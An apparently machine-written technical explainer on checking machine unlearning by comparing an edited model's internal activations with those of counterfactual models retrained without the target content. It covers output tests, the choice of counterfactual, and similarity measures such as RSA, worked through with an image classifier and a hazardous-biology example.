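# Using representational similarity to check whether an edited AI model matches one never trained on the target content

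## What is compared, and why outputs may not be enough

Developers may later want to remove some of what a neural network learned from its training data, such as a patient's records or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. They could retrain the network without that material, but doing this for every request is far too expensive with a large model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the trained network directly, with the aim of making it resemble one never trained on the material. Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, and several related measures offer a way to check this resemblance by comparing what happens inside two networks when both receive the same inputs.

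### Three models and two cases

The check involves three models. The *original model* is trained on all the data. The *target content* is the data, knowledge or behaviour that must be removed. An intervention removes it from the original model, producing the *edited model*. The same training procedure, run without the target content, produces the *counterfactual model*, which is called a *retrained model* if it is trained from scratch on the remaining data.

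The running example is an image classifier that has to forget one class. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) both train a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on it and then try to remove a class such as airplanes. In that case, the 5,000 airplane pictures are the *forget set* and the other 45,000 are the *retain set*. Retraining a network of this size takes little compute, so a real counterfactual model can be trained on the retain set alone.

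In the safety example, a language model has to forget hazardous biology, and the comparison is harder to make than with the classifier. The counterfactual would be a model pretrained on the same text minus the dangerous parts, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that auditing and filtering pretraining data precisely at that scale remains impractical. The two sets divide the classifier's training data exactly, but for a language model they are usually curated examples of unwanted and wanted abilities, and need not come from the training data at all. Lee and colleagues do test their method on a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, but where they need a true counterfactual, they use small models and harmless stand-ins for the hazard: Korean text in one experiment, multiplication and division in another. What follows about biology is therefore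 partly an argument by analogy.

### Activations, and why their coordinates differ

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. For a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. Recording the activations of a layer's $p$ units for $n$ inputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines this $n \times p$ activation matrix as the layer's representation. The last layer of a ResNet-18 before the output has 512 units, so 1,000 airplane photographs give a matrix of 1,000 by 512.

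Subtracting the edited model's matrix from the counterfactual model's is not a meaningful comparison, because the same column can represent different things in each. Which unit responds to what is an accident of the *seed*, a number that fixes the random initial weights and the random order of the training data. Swapping two units, along with the weights into and out of them, swaps their columns in the matrix but leaves the network's function unchanged.

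Two consecutive linear layers allow even more freedom. Suppose a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, with $W_1 x$ as its hidden layer. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ give the same output because $Q$ cancels, but the hidden layer becomes $QW_1x$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of solutions for such two-layer linear networks. To show how little the task constrains the hidden layer, the paper constructs a solution whose hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. The network still perfectly solves its task, which involves an unrelated hierarchy of items.

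Real language models show the same thing in a milder form. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For every neuron in one model, it found the most correlated neuron in each of four others over 100 million tokens of text, then subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would give. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model exceeded the paper's threshold of 0.5, compared with about 4% in the small model. The models' outputs also differ slightly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across seeds and found that only the larger models' predictions became similar again late in training.

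An edited model starts from the original model's weights and so inherits its coordinates, while a model retrained from a fresh seed has its own. A useful comparison therefore needs something that survives a change of seed, so it has to ignore the order of the units and probably rotations too. The natural candidate is the pattern of similarities between inputs, such as whether the layer places airplanes near birds and far from frogs. The elephant example shows that even this pattern can be arbitrary. But Braun and colleagues also proved that all linear solutions with the smallest possible weights share the same pattern, and that networks robust to noise in their weights have to use task-specific representations. Their simulations suggest that these principles carry over to nonlinear networks. This gives some reason to expect independently trained models to share the pattern, though how far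 they do has to be measured.

### What output tests measure

Most evaluations of unlearning examine only the model's outputs. *Forget accuracy* is the share of forget-set examples that the edited model still classifies correctly, and *retain accuracy* is the same for the retain set. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compute both measures on the training images and again on unseen images of the same classes, which distinguishes forgetting particular images from forgetting the class. Retain accuracy shows whether unlearning has damaged the model's performance on the classes it was meant to keep. In tests by Yong and colleagues, one method used to make a model forget airplanes reduced forget accuracy to zero, but it also reduced retain accuracy to 28%, from 98% in the original model.

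The right forget accuracy depends on what is being forgotten. A classifier retrained without any airplanes scores zero on them because it never learned to answer "airplane". If the forget set is instead a random 1% of the records in a table, a retrained model will get most of them right, as it does with other unseen records. A score of zero would then suggest a problem. Kim and colleagues therefore score the gap between the edited and retrained models, rather than treating low forget accuracy as good in itself.

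The third common test is *membership inference*, a simulated attack that uses a model's outputs to predict whether a given example was in its training data. Networks tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier to separate retain-set images from unseen ones by the model's confidence, then apply it to the forget set. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026), which mainly covers tabular data, uses a threshold on the model's loss and counts the edit as passing when the attack's accuracy is within 0.05 of 0.50, the accuracy expected from guessing.

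This test can show that individual records have left a visible trace, which accuracy cannot, but it needs the same calibration. On one small credit dataset, the attack reached 0.70 against the retrained model, which had not been trained on the removed records. For forgetting a whole class, Gao and colleagues consider membership inference irrelevant, because the concern is whether the knowledge can come back, not whether a particular picture was used. Yong and colleagues still report it and count lower scores as better. One of their edited models scored 4%, but their retrained model scored 26%, so the lower score did not match that of a model never trained on the class.

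Even together, these tests cover only the inputs used. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can agree closely because the inputs are easy, yet disagree on unusual ones.

### Same answers, different features

A more fundamental limit of comparing outputs is that a network's features can change without affecting its scores. The classifier can be written as $f(x) = W h(x)$, where the *feature extractor* $h$ is everything up to the last hidden layer and the *output head* $W$ is a matrix that turns the features into one score per class. In the running example, $W$ turns 512 numbers into 10, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score.

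Yong and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Start from a retrained model and choose a nonzero vector $z_0$ with $Wz_0 = 0$. Now build a second model whose features are $h(x) + z_0$ for every image in the forget set and $h(x)$ for every image in the retain set. Its scores on the forget set are $Wh(x) + Wz_0 = Wh(x)$, exactly those of the retrained model. No test of outputs on those images can tell the two apart, and yet the second model marks every airplane internally with a shift of its own. They call the theorem modest, and it is: such a model exists, but nothing in the proof makes an unlearning method likely to find it. (Nor would every internal measure notice. The shift is the same for all airplanes, so a comparison restricted to airplanes that first subtracts their average would miss it.)

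Gao and colleagues give a practical example. They froze the feature extractor and let the unlearning method adjust only the head. With the simplest method, further training on the retain set, forget accuracy fell from 94% to zero while retain accuracy slipped from 94.0% to 93.2%. These results are close to ideal by the usual tests, yet the features are still those of the original model. When the same method could change the whole network, forget accuracy fell only to 48%, so the edit that removed nothing from the features scored better on the accuracy test.

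They also explain how a head can do this. Late in training, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly around their average, and the head's weight vector for the class points toward that average. Under this assumption, and with the features held fixed, an unlearning method that raises the loss on airplanes does best by reversing the direction of the airplane vector. Airplane images then score lowest of all on "airplane", but their features still form a tight cluster one layer below.

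This argument needs amending for language models, whose output heads have far more outputs than inputs. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens using a representation with roughly a thousand units, so there is normally no direction in which the representation can change without affecting the outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem showing that if two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their features and output vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then their last-layer features are the same up to an invertible linear map.

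The positive theorem depends on the outputs matching exactly. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close but whose features are unrelated. As they scaled up the head's weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A similarity score that would be 1 for linearly equivalent features never rose above 0.001. This happens because each model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, so the tiny probabilities of the other answers, which reflect how the features are arranged, barely affect the divergence. These pairs are artificial, and the theorem covers only the last layer. The question is still open for earlier layers.

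Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that matching outputs may not be enough in a trained language model. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a counterfactual model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the counterfactual's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the remaining mismatch was close to zero. Judged by outputs, this is about as good as unlearning could get. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the edited model learned it much faster than the counterfactual did. A newly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs showed no such advantage, so the difference must lie in what the edited model kept from its earlier training. The experiment did not compare activations, so it does not show whether a similarity measure would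 have detected what remained.

### If only behaviour matters

There is still a respectable case for comparing only outputs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, observe that infinitely many different networks produce the same behaviour, and that which of them training reached may be irrelevant to anyone who can only send queries. Requiring an internal match would then penalise harmless differences. Protecting only against queries also allowed them a better trade-off between forgetting and accuracy. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, make a similar choice formally. For a class of simpler models, they let the deletion algorithm keep a secret internal state that differs from what retraining would have left, provided that what it publishes is statistically indistinguishable from the result of retraining. This allows more efficient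 algorithms. However, what they publish is the model itself, not just its predictions. Their principle is that whatever an observer can access must look retrained, which would include a model's features if the observer can download its weights.

The disagreement is largely about what access people have to the model and what happens to it next. For a fixed classifier behind a query interface, an internal mismatch may never matter. For a language model whose weights are public, or whose customers can fine-tune it, the Korean experiment fairly illustrates the risk. Golatkar and colleagues themselves do not count hiding a class from a model's output as proper forgetting, because the information is still there. They add that similar outputs on ordinary inputs do not rule out a specially crafted query that extracts more. However, an internal mismatch does not prove that knowledge remains, because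 an edit can disturb the features in ways unrelated to airplanes. Yong and colleagues offer the internal comparison as a stricter diagnostic, without claiming that every application needs it.

An edited model should be as close to the counterfactual models, which are retrained without the target content, as they are to one another. Its features can still carry some trace of airplanes, since even a classifier retrained without them develops general visual features that partly separate airplanes from other things. It also doesn't need to match any one retrained model perfectly, because retrained models differ among themselves. Yong and colleagues retrained ten classifiers without the airplanes, changing only the seed, and compared one further retrained model with them on airplane images. Its similarity to the ten averaged 0.80, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so an edited model that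 scored 0.80 would be as close to them as another retrained model was.

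## Choosing the model that stands for "never trained on it"

The counterfactual model for the airplane classifier depends on which pictures the developer leaves out before retraining. All 5,000 airplane pictures are labelled, so the developer can leave out every one, and the retrained network never learns the class. If the developer could find only 500 of them, a network retrained without those 500 would still recognise airplanes about as well as before, because it would have the other 4,500 to learn from. Either network could arguably count as the model that was never trained on the target content, but an edited model cannot match both.

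### Removing examples or removing a concept

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that research on unlearning has mixed up these two aims. They call removing listed examples *untraining* and reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour, though most papers use *unlearning* for both.

Training on data $D$ produces the original model $A(D)$. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes this model, a forget set $S$ of examples listed for removal, and the data, and returns the edited model $U(A(D), S, D)$. The forget set contains some or all of $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of every example in $D$ that shows the concept. If the goal is untraining, the edited model should be indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S)$, the model trained without the listed examples. If the goal is to remove the concept, it should be indistinguishable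 from $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. The algorithm receives the same $S$ either way, so removing a concept means generalising from the listed examples to unlisted ones.

Untraining and concept removal have the same target when the forget set contains every example of the concept, as with all 5,000 airplanes. Otherwise, the choice depends on the purpose of the edit. Untraining fits a patient's withdrawal of consent, because other patients' records stay in the data and the counterfactual model may have learned a great deal about the same disease from them. Concept removal fits hazardous biology, because the curated documents are only a sample of the text that could have taught it.

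Choosing the wrong counterfactual can reverse the result of the check. If the forget set holds 500 ordinary airplane pictures, the unedited model is already similar to $A(D \setminus S)$. A comparison with $A(D \setminus S)$ would therefore pass an edit that did nothing and fail one that removed airplanes thoroughly. Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar point about differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect a model. Untraining one example from such a model requires no change, but removing a concept requires a large one.

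Some abilities have no counterfactual of this kind, because no well-defined part of the training data accounts for them. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection as a possible example, since so many different images teach it. Even where $S^{\text{full}}$ exists in principle, developers often cannot list everything in it.

### What a correct counterfactual can still do

A correct counterfactual may get many forget examples right, as with the randomly chosen table records mentioned earlier. Triantafillou and colleagues make this precise with a memorisation score due to Feldman. For an example $x$ with label $y$, it is

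$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[A(D) \text{ predicts } y] - \Pr[A(D \setminus \{x\}) \text{ predicts } y],$$

where the probabilities are over seeds. A cat picture with the label "chair" scores high, because only a model trained on that picture would give that answer. A clear picture of an airplane scores near zero if thousands of similar ones remain. Untraining should remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the listed examples.

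Some ability can survive the removal of every example of a concept, because the rest of the data teaches part of it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check, then showed them the first check of other games. The models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. They lacked something narrower, the restriction that check places on legal moves. A related model, which saw replies to check in its input but never had to predict them, put 48% of its probability on moves that the check made illegal, compared with 2% for the normally trained model.

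Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, when they withheld viral proteins from some models' training data. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models still made 36% of that gain over the same range of sizes.

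The right target for the biology example is a model that never read the dangerous documents. Such a model would still know ordinary biology and could infer some of what the documents contain. If an edited model does worse than that, the edit has probably removed or disrupted something else.

### A distribution, not a single model

Since retrained models differ with the seed, $A(D \setminus S)$ is really a distribution over models. The standard definition of unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Neel and colleagues, compares two distributions. An algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

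$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words, no property of the finished model may be much more common after retraining than after unlearning, or the reverse. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small exception. If both are zero, the distributions are identical. For a concept, $S^{\text{full}}$ replaces $S$ in the retraining term.

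The definition is about weights, but it also covers anything computed from them, including a similarity score. Let $R$ be the set of networks whose responses to airplane images have a similarity score above 0.9 with a fixed reference network. Suppose 2% of retrained networks and 60% of edited ones fall in this set. With $\delta = 0.01$, the definition requires $0.60 \le 0.02\,e^{\varepsilon} + 0.01$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.4 and the guarantee is very weak. If the two percentages agree, some other set $R$ may still separate the distributions, so similarity scores can count against a claim of unlearning but cannot establish it.

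A developer usually has one edited model to judge, so the test is whether its score falls within the spread of scores from several retrained models. Yong and colleagues also compare all 45 pairs of their ten retrained classifiers, recording how the features of the forget set shift from one member of each pair to the other. These shifts come from a change of seed alone, so an edited model's mismatch is more meaningful when it looks unlike them.

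### Training in stages

Developers train language models in stages, and the result depends on the order of those stages as well as on the data and the seed. The notation $A(D)$ doesn't show this order. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that this dependence on order can make the target unreachable for a common class of methods. The paper uses *retrain equivalence* to mean that the edited and retrained models make nearly the same predictions, with an average squared difference on a test set below some tolerance.

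Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. There are two datasets, $A$ and $B$, and each training stage minimises

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

which fits the current data while penalising movement away from the previous stage's weights. One model trains on $A$ and then $B$, and another on $B$ and then $A$. They have seen the same data but end with different weights. Both then go through gradient ascent on a forget set $(X_U, y_U)$ of $k$ examples, which means taking steps that increase the error on it:

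$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top (X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Write this update for each model and subtract one from the other. The labels $y_U$ cancel, and the difference between the models' weights obeys

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U.$$

In the directions that the forget examples span, $M$ has positive eigenvalues, so each step multiplies the difference by more than one. With an eigenvalue of 0.05, a difference grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. Ordinary training has a minus sign instead of the plus, so small enough steps shrink these differences. Yu and colleagues prove that the initial difference has a nonzero part in these directions and that this part affects the predictions, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can be within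 the tolerance of a given retrained model.

The method still fails here under the seemingly fairer comparison, where each history gets its own counterfactual, trained in the matching order, because the gap between the two counterfactuals is fixed while the gap between the edited models keeps growing. A better reason for caution is that unlimited gradient ascent on a squared error eventually ruins any linear model, so the practical question is what happens in the first few steps.

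Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base language models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. Then they tried to unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants. Removing the refusal stage from any of the four sequences leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four models have the same counterfactual, apart from the random seed.

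Models that had learned the material in different orders responded differently to unlearning. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. Forgetting was slowest straight after learning in every combination of model and method except one. In the largest models, the effect on mathematics accuracy differed between orders by 20 percentage points or more. Some pairs of models began with nearly identical predictions and then diverged, so their internal states had differed in a way that their outputs did not show.

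Training order also affected how deep the forgetting went. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two phrasings of the same unsafe answer, plus a refusal, in six orders. They then made the model unlearn one phrasing. The other phrasing survived in four of the orders and faded along with the first in the other two.

These results apply to *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also train on retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and methods with formal certificates. They trained no counterfactual in these experiments, so it is unknown which order, if any, produced a model close to it. Anyone comparing representations should train the counterfactual in the same stages and order as the original, leaving out only the target content. A good score for one edited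 model is weak evidence that the method will work on a model with a different training history.

### Shared ancestry

The edited model starts from the original's weights, and most edits are small compared with the training that came before, so it will resemble the original in ways that have nothing to do with airplanes. Suppose it scores 0.95 against the original and 0.78 against a retrained network. If two networks trained on all ten classes from different seeds score only 0.80 against each other, most of the gap between 0.95 and 0.78 may come from the inherited weights rather than from any remaining knowledge of airplanes.

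The control is to train more full-data models from other seeds. The edited model can then be compared with two groups of networks it does not descend from, one trained with airplanes and one without. If it is closer to the full-data group on airplane images, inherited coordinates and other accidents of its own seed cannot explain why. The original model should go through the same comparison to show where an unedited model falls.

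*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to its reference points. Its method deletes a class from a network by computing a single correction to the weights, without further training. To evaluate the method, the paper plots each edited classifier's similarity to the original model against its similarity to a retrained one, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score with a maximum of 1. Each unlearning method is repeated with five seeds. The reference score for retraining comes from pairs of retrained models with different seeds, so it is below 1. The reference score for the original also comes from a comparison across seeds, because a model's similarity to itself is 1 by definition, however it was trained. It is worth comparing every edited model on the plot across seeds too.

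Using other seeds does not remove every effect of training history. Learning something and then having it overwritten may leave traces in an edited model, whatever the content was. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this in speech recognition. The researchers trained models on German, switched them abruptly to French, and measured how much they still resembled German-only models when processing German. Pairs of models trained on the same language from different seeds gave an upper reference, and pairs with one German-only and one French-only model gave a lower one. The control model was trained on English before French, and never on German.

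Long after the switch to French, the early layers of the German-to-French models remained closer to German-only models than the lower reference was. On a scale where that reference is zero, this trace averaged 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% to 13.7%. The control models, which learned English before French, showed a trace of 6.3%, with an interval from 2.4% to 10.2%. Much of the resemblance may therefore come from having learned any Germanic language first, so Plantinga and colleagues had to use a relearning test to isolate the part specific to German.

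The equivalent for the classifier would be a network trained on the nine other classes plus a substitute tenth class, which the developer then removes with the same unlearning method. This network was never trained on airplanes, so any resemblance to full-data models in how it represents airplane images cannot come from airplane training data.

### Language models trained without one domain

Outsiders rarely know what is in a large language model's training data $D$, so a usable counterfactual model has to come from someone who controls pretraining and runs it twice, with and without the target content.

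O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for text related to biological threats. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did it on a much smaller scale with points of English grammar and facts, to test methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. Marosi and Antal filtered web text as well as chess games. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models are a useful comparison from outside language.

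| Study | Models | Withheld content | Unfiltered and filtered performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Text on dual-use biology | Filtered models near chance when scored on each answer separately |
| Marosi and Antal | 7 billion parameters | 97% of text on the programming language Rust | 76% and 52% accuracy on Rust terms |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 type, up to 5.6 billion tokens | Sentences with words such as "anymore" in negative contexts | 86% and 54% on pairs of sentences, where chance is 50% |
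| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Rank correlation for viral mutations lower by 0.12 in the largest filtered model |

The biology models are the closest to the safety example. O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. Their strong filter removed any document with at least two such terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter sent the flagged final-phase documents to a trained classifier, which restored many of them, so only 5.0% of that phase was removed. Both filters tend to remove too much rather than too little, which avoids the need for the precise filtering that Lee and colleagues considered impractical. But this means their counterfactual model was also not trained on some harmless biology. If an edited model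 differs from it on biology texts, the cause may be ordinary science that the edit rightly kept.

The opposite error is leakage, where some of the target content stays in the filtered data. Marosi and Antal left in 3% of the usual amount of Rust, and the resulting model still wrote Rust programs that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that accuracy on one construction, sentences such as "There are few cars", stayed well above chance after filtering, and they suspect that the filter missed examples. Facts were even harder to filter out. Removing the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, along with many that mention only one, lowered accuracy on facts well supported by Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%. If the counterfactual model hardly differs from the original, the comparison is of little use because an unedited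 model would pass it. Protein content can leak through near copies, so Maiwald and colleagues also trained models without the non-viral relatives of viral proteins.

It therefore makes sense to test the counterfactual before relying on it. Sindlinger and colleagues keep only the test items the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong. The same selection would work for comparing representations, as long as the items both models get right are kept as a control.

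How the developers paired the models also matters. Sindlinger and colleagues give the full and filtered models the same starting weights but a different data order, and they use one seed for each amount of data. The shared starting weights may make the pair more alike than independently trained models, and a single seed can't show how much results vary between seeds. Comparing the models trained with strong and weak biology filters can't show this either, because their training data differ. Marosi and Antal used two seeds in a set of 48 smaller runs, which filtered astronomy, Rust and Chinese text to varying degrees, but their models had only 20 to 300 million parameters. None of these projects has close to ten retrained models with billions of parameters.

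A filtered model also trains on less text unless the removed text is replaced. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Marosi and Antal instead compare models at the point where they predict the rest of the text equally well, which separates the effect of the missing domain from general training progress. Either approach is defensible, but some correction is needed, because a counterfactual model that is less well trained will differ from the original everywhere, not just on the target content.

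Filtering takes little compute compared with pretraining. The classifier for the biology filter used 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Most of the compute goes to the second pretraining run, and each additional seed would require another. For smaller experiments, Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all of theirs would take about 730 GPU-hours, which a university group could manage.

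O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so nobody needs to pay for the training runs again. The suite combines filtering with safeguards added after training, so it comes close to supplying an original, an edited and a counterfactual model from one source. It cannot serve as the counterfactual for another company's model, because differences in architecture and data would outweigh the effect of the missing biology texts. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they filtered out, so a test has to use other texts on the same subjects.

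The task is much easier if the target content entered during fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues also test their method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about fictitious authors. The counterfactual is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the 90% of the facts that should stay. This fine-tuning takes little compute, so it can be repeated with several seeds. The original, edited and counterfactual models also all descend from one pretrained model, which reduces the ancestry problem, though only the original and edited models share a fine-tuning run.

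### With only the original model

Many developers will have no counterfactual, just the model before and after the edit. Comparing the two can still give a firm negative result. If a layer's activations on airplane images are the same as before, or differ only by a rotation, a linear classifier can still read from them anything it could before the edit. Gao and colleagues' classifier would fail this check, because its forget accuracy fell to zero through changes to the output head alone. The comparison can also show which layers the edit changed, and whether it changed the response to airplanes more than to birds.

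Low similarity to the original model cannot show that the edit succeeded. The counterfactual may itself be quite similar to the original, since a model trained on nine classes of photographs learns most of the same visual features as one trained on ten. A lower score is therefore not always better, and adding random noise to the weights would lower it too. One of the safeguards in *Deep Ignorance*, *circuit breaking*, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text become orthogonal to the original's, making them very different by design. Yet further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguard, while the filtered models gained no harmful knowledge from the same training.

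A developer can fill part of the gap by training small models with and without a harmless domain, applying the planned edit, and measuring how similar the original and counterfactual normally are at each layer. Marosi and Antal found that small models predicted fairly well how much withholding examples would delay a skill in a 7-billion-parameter model. That result concerns behaviour, however, and nobody has shown that similarity scores carry over from small models to large ones in the same way. For the large model, the evidence would support a statement such as "the edit changed the middle layers' response to hazardous biology more than their response to other biology", but not the claim that the model now resembles one never trained on the hazardous material.

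## Choosing a similarity measure and computing it

The developer runs the same inputs through the counterfactual model and the edited model, then uses a similarity measure to reduce the two activation matrices to one number. Klabunde and colleagues list more than thirty such measures. These can give very different results for the same pair of models, and an example small enough to check by hand shows why.

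Suppose that the layer of interest has two units in the original model and one in the counterfactual. Four inputs produce these activations:

| Input | Original model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3) |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (3) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3) |

The first unit separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, a distinction both models learned. The original's second unit separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. This second distinction is the target content, and the counterfactual does not represent it. Suppose the edit did nothing, so the edited model is still the original. A linear classifier could read the target content from its activations without error, so a useful measure should show a clear mismatch with the counterfactual. Below, $X$ is the original's 4 × 2 activation matrix and $Y$ is the counterfactual's 4 × 1 activation matrix.

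### What the measure should ignore

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between representations, so choosing one means deciding which differences to ignore. Three kinds of difference matter most here.

The first is rotation, which here includes reflections and any reordering of the units. It preserves all distances and angles between inputs, and it must not affect a comparison between networks with different seeds.

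A similarity measure that ignores uniform scaling can miss an edit if every input comes from the same class. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, and the next layer can usually compensate for it. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), who propose an unlearning method for image models in *POUR*, count it as an advantage that a measure stays stable when unlearning shrinks or expands all features uniformly. But if the inputs are all airplanes, an edit that shrinks the response to every airplane to a hundredth of its size gets exactly the same score as no edit. Including other classes in the same comparison exposes the change, because the responses to airplanes shrink relative to the others.

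The third and most disputed kind is an arbitrary invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions and squeeze others. The argument for ignoring it is that the next layer can undo it, as in the two-layer linear networks described earlier. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections. One is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank. To see why in the square case, suppose $X$ and $Y$ are invertible $n \times n$ matrices. Then $A = X^{-1}Y$ is an invertible map with $XA = Y$, so the measure scores them as identical. With the classifier's 512 units and only 500 airplane photographs, almost any two networks would match perfectly.

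They also object that the amount of variance along a direction carries information. Gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). A measure unaffected by invertible maps would give the same score to a pair of networks that agree only in their largest components as to a pair that agree only in their smallest.

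For unlearning, each choice has a drawback. Suppose an edit shrinks the second unit's activations in the example from ±1 to ±0.1. A linear classifier can still read the target content perfectly, yet a measure that depends on scale moves almost all the way to a perfect match. A measure that ignores invertible maps shows no change, but it counts faint directions as heavily as strong ones, and real networks contain many faint directions that vary with the seed.

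### Representational similarity analysis

In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models that have no units in common with a brain. The method first compares each system's responses to different inputs with one another, then compares the two sets of results.

For every pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, compute the distance between their activations. With squared Euclidean distance, this is

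$$D^X_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. These distances form the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal. Do the same for $Y$, take the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal of each RDM, and correlate the two lists. For 1,000 photographs, each list has 499,500 entries. In the example there are six:

| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
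|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation between the rows is about 0.995, out of a maximum of 1. The target content changes four of the six distances, but only by 4 each, which is small compared with the gap between near and far pairs.

Spearman's rank correlation gives a different impression. It replaces each distance with its position in the sorted list and comes to 0.87, because the original puts 40 above 36 where the counterfactual has a tie. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations for brain data because a scanner may distort the distances nonlinearly. That reason is weaker for a neural network, whose activations a developer can record exactly. But ranks give small distances more influence, which helps here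 but can amplify meaningless differences.

Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's $\tau_A$ to Spearman's coefficient when a model predicts many tied distances. $\tau_A$ is the number of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, the unedited model scores 8/15, or 0.53, against the counterfactual. The counterfactual gets the same score against itself because tied pairs never count as agreement, so the coefficient cannot distinguish the unedited model from a perfect match. Exact ties like these are rare in real activations, but scoring a model against itself is still a useful check before using a measure.

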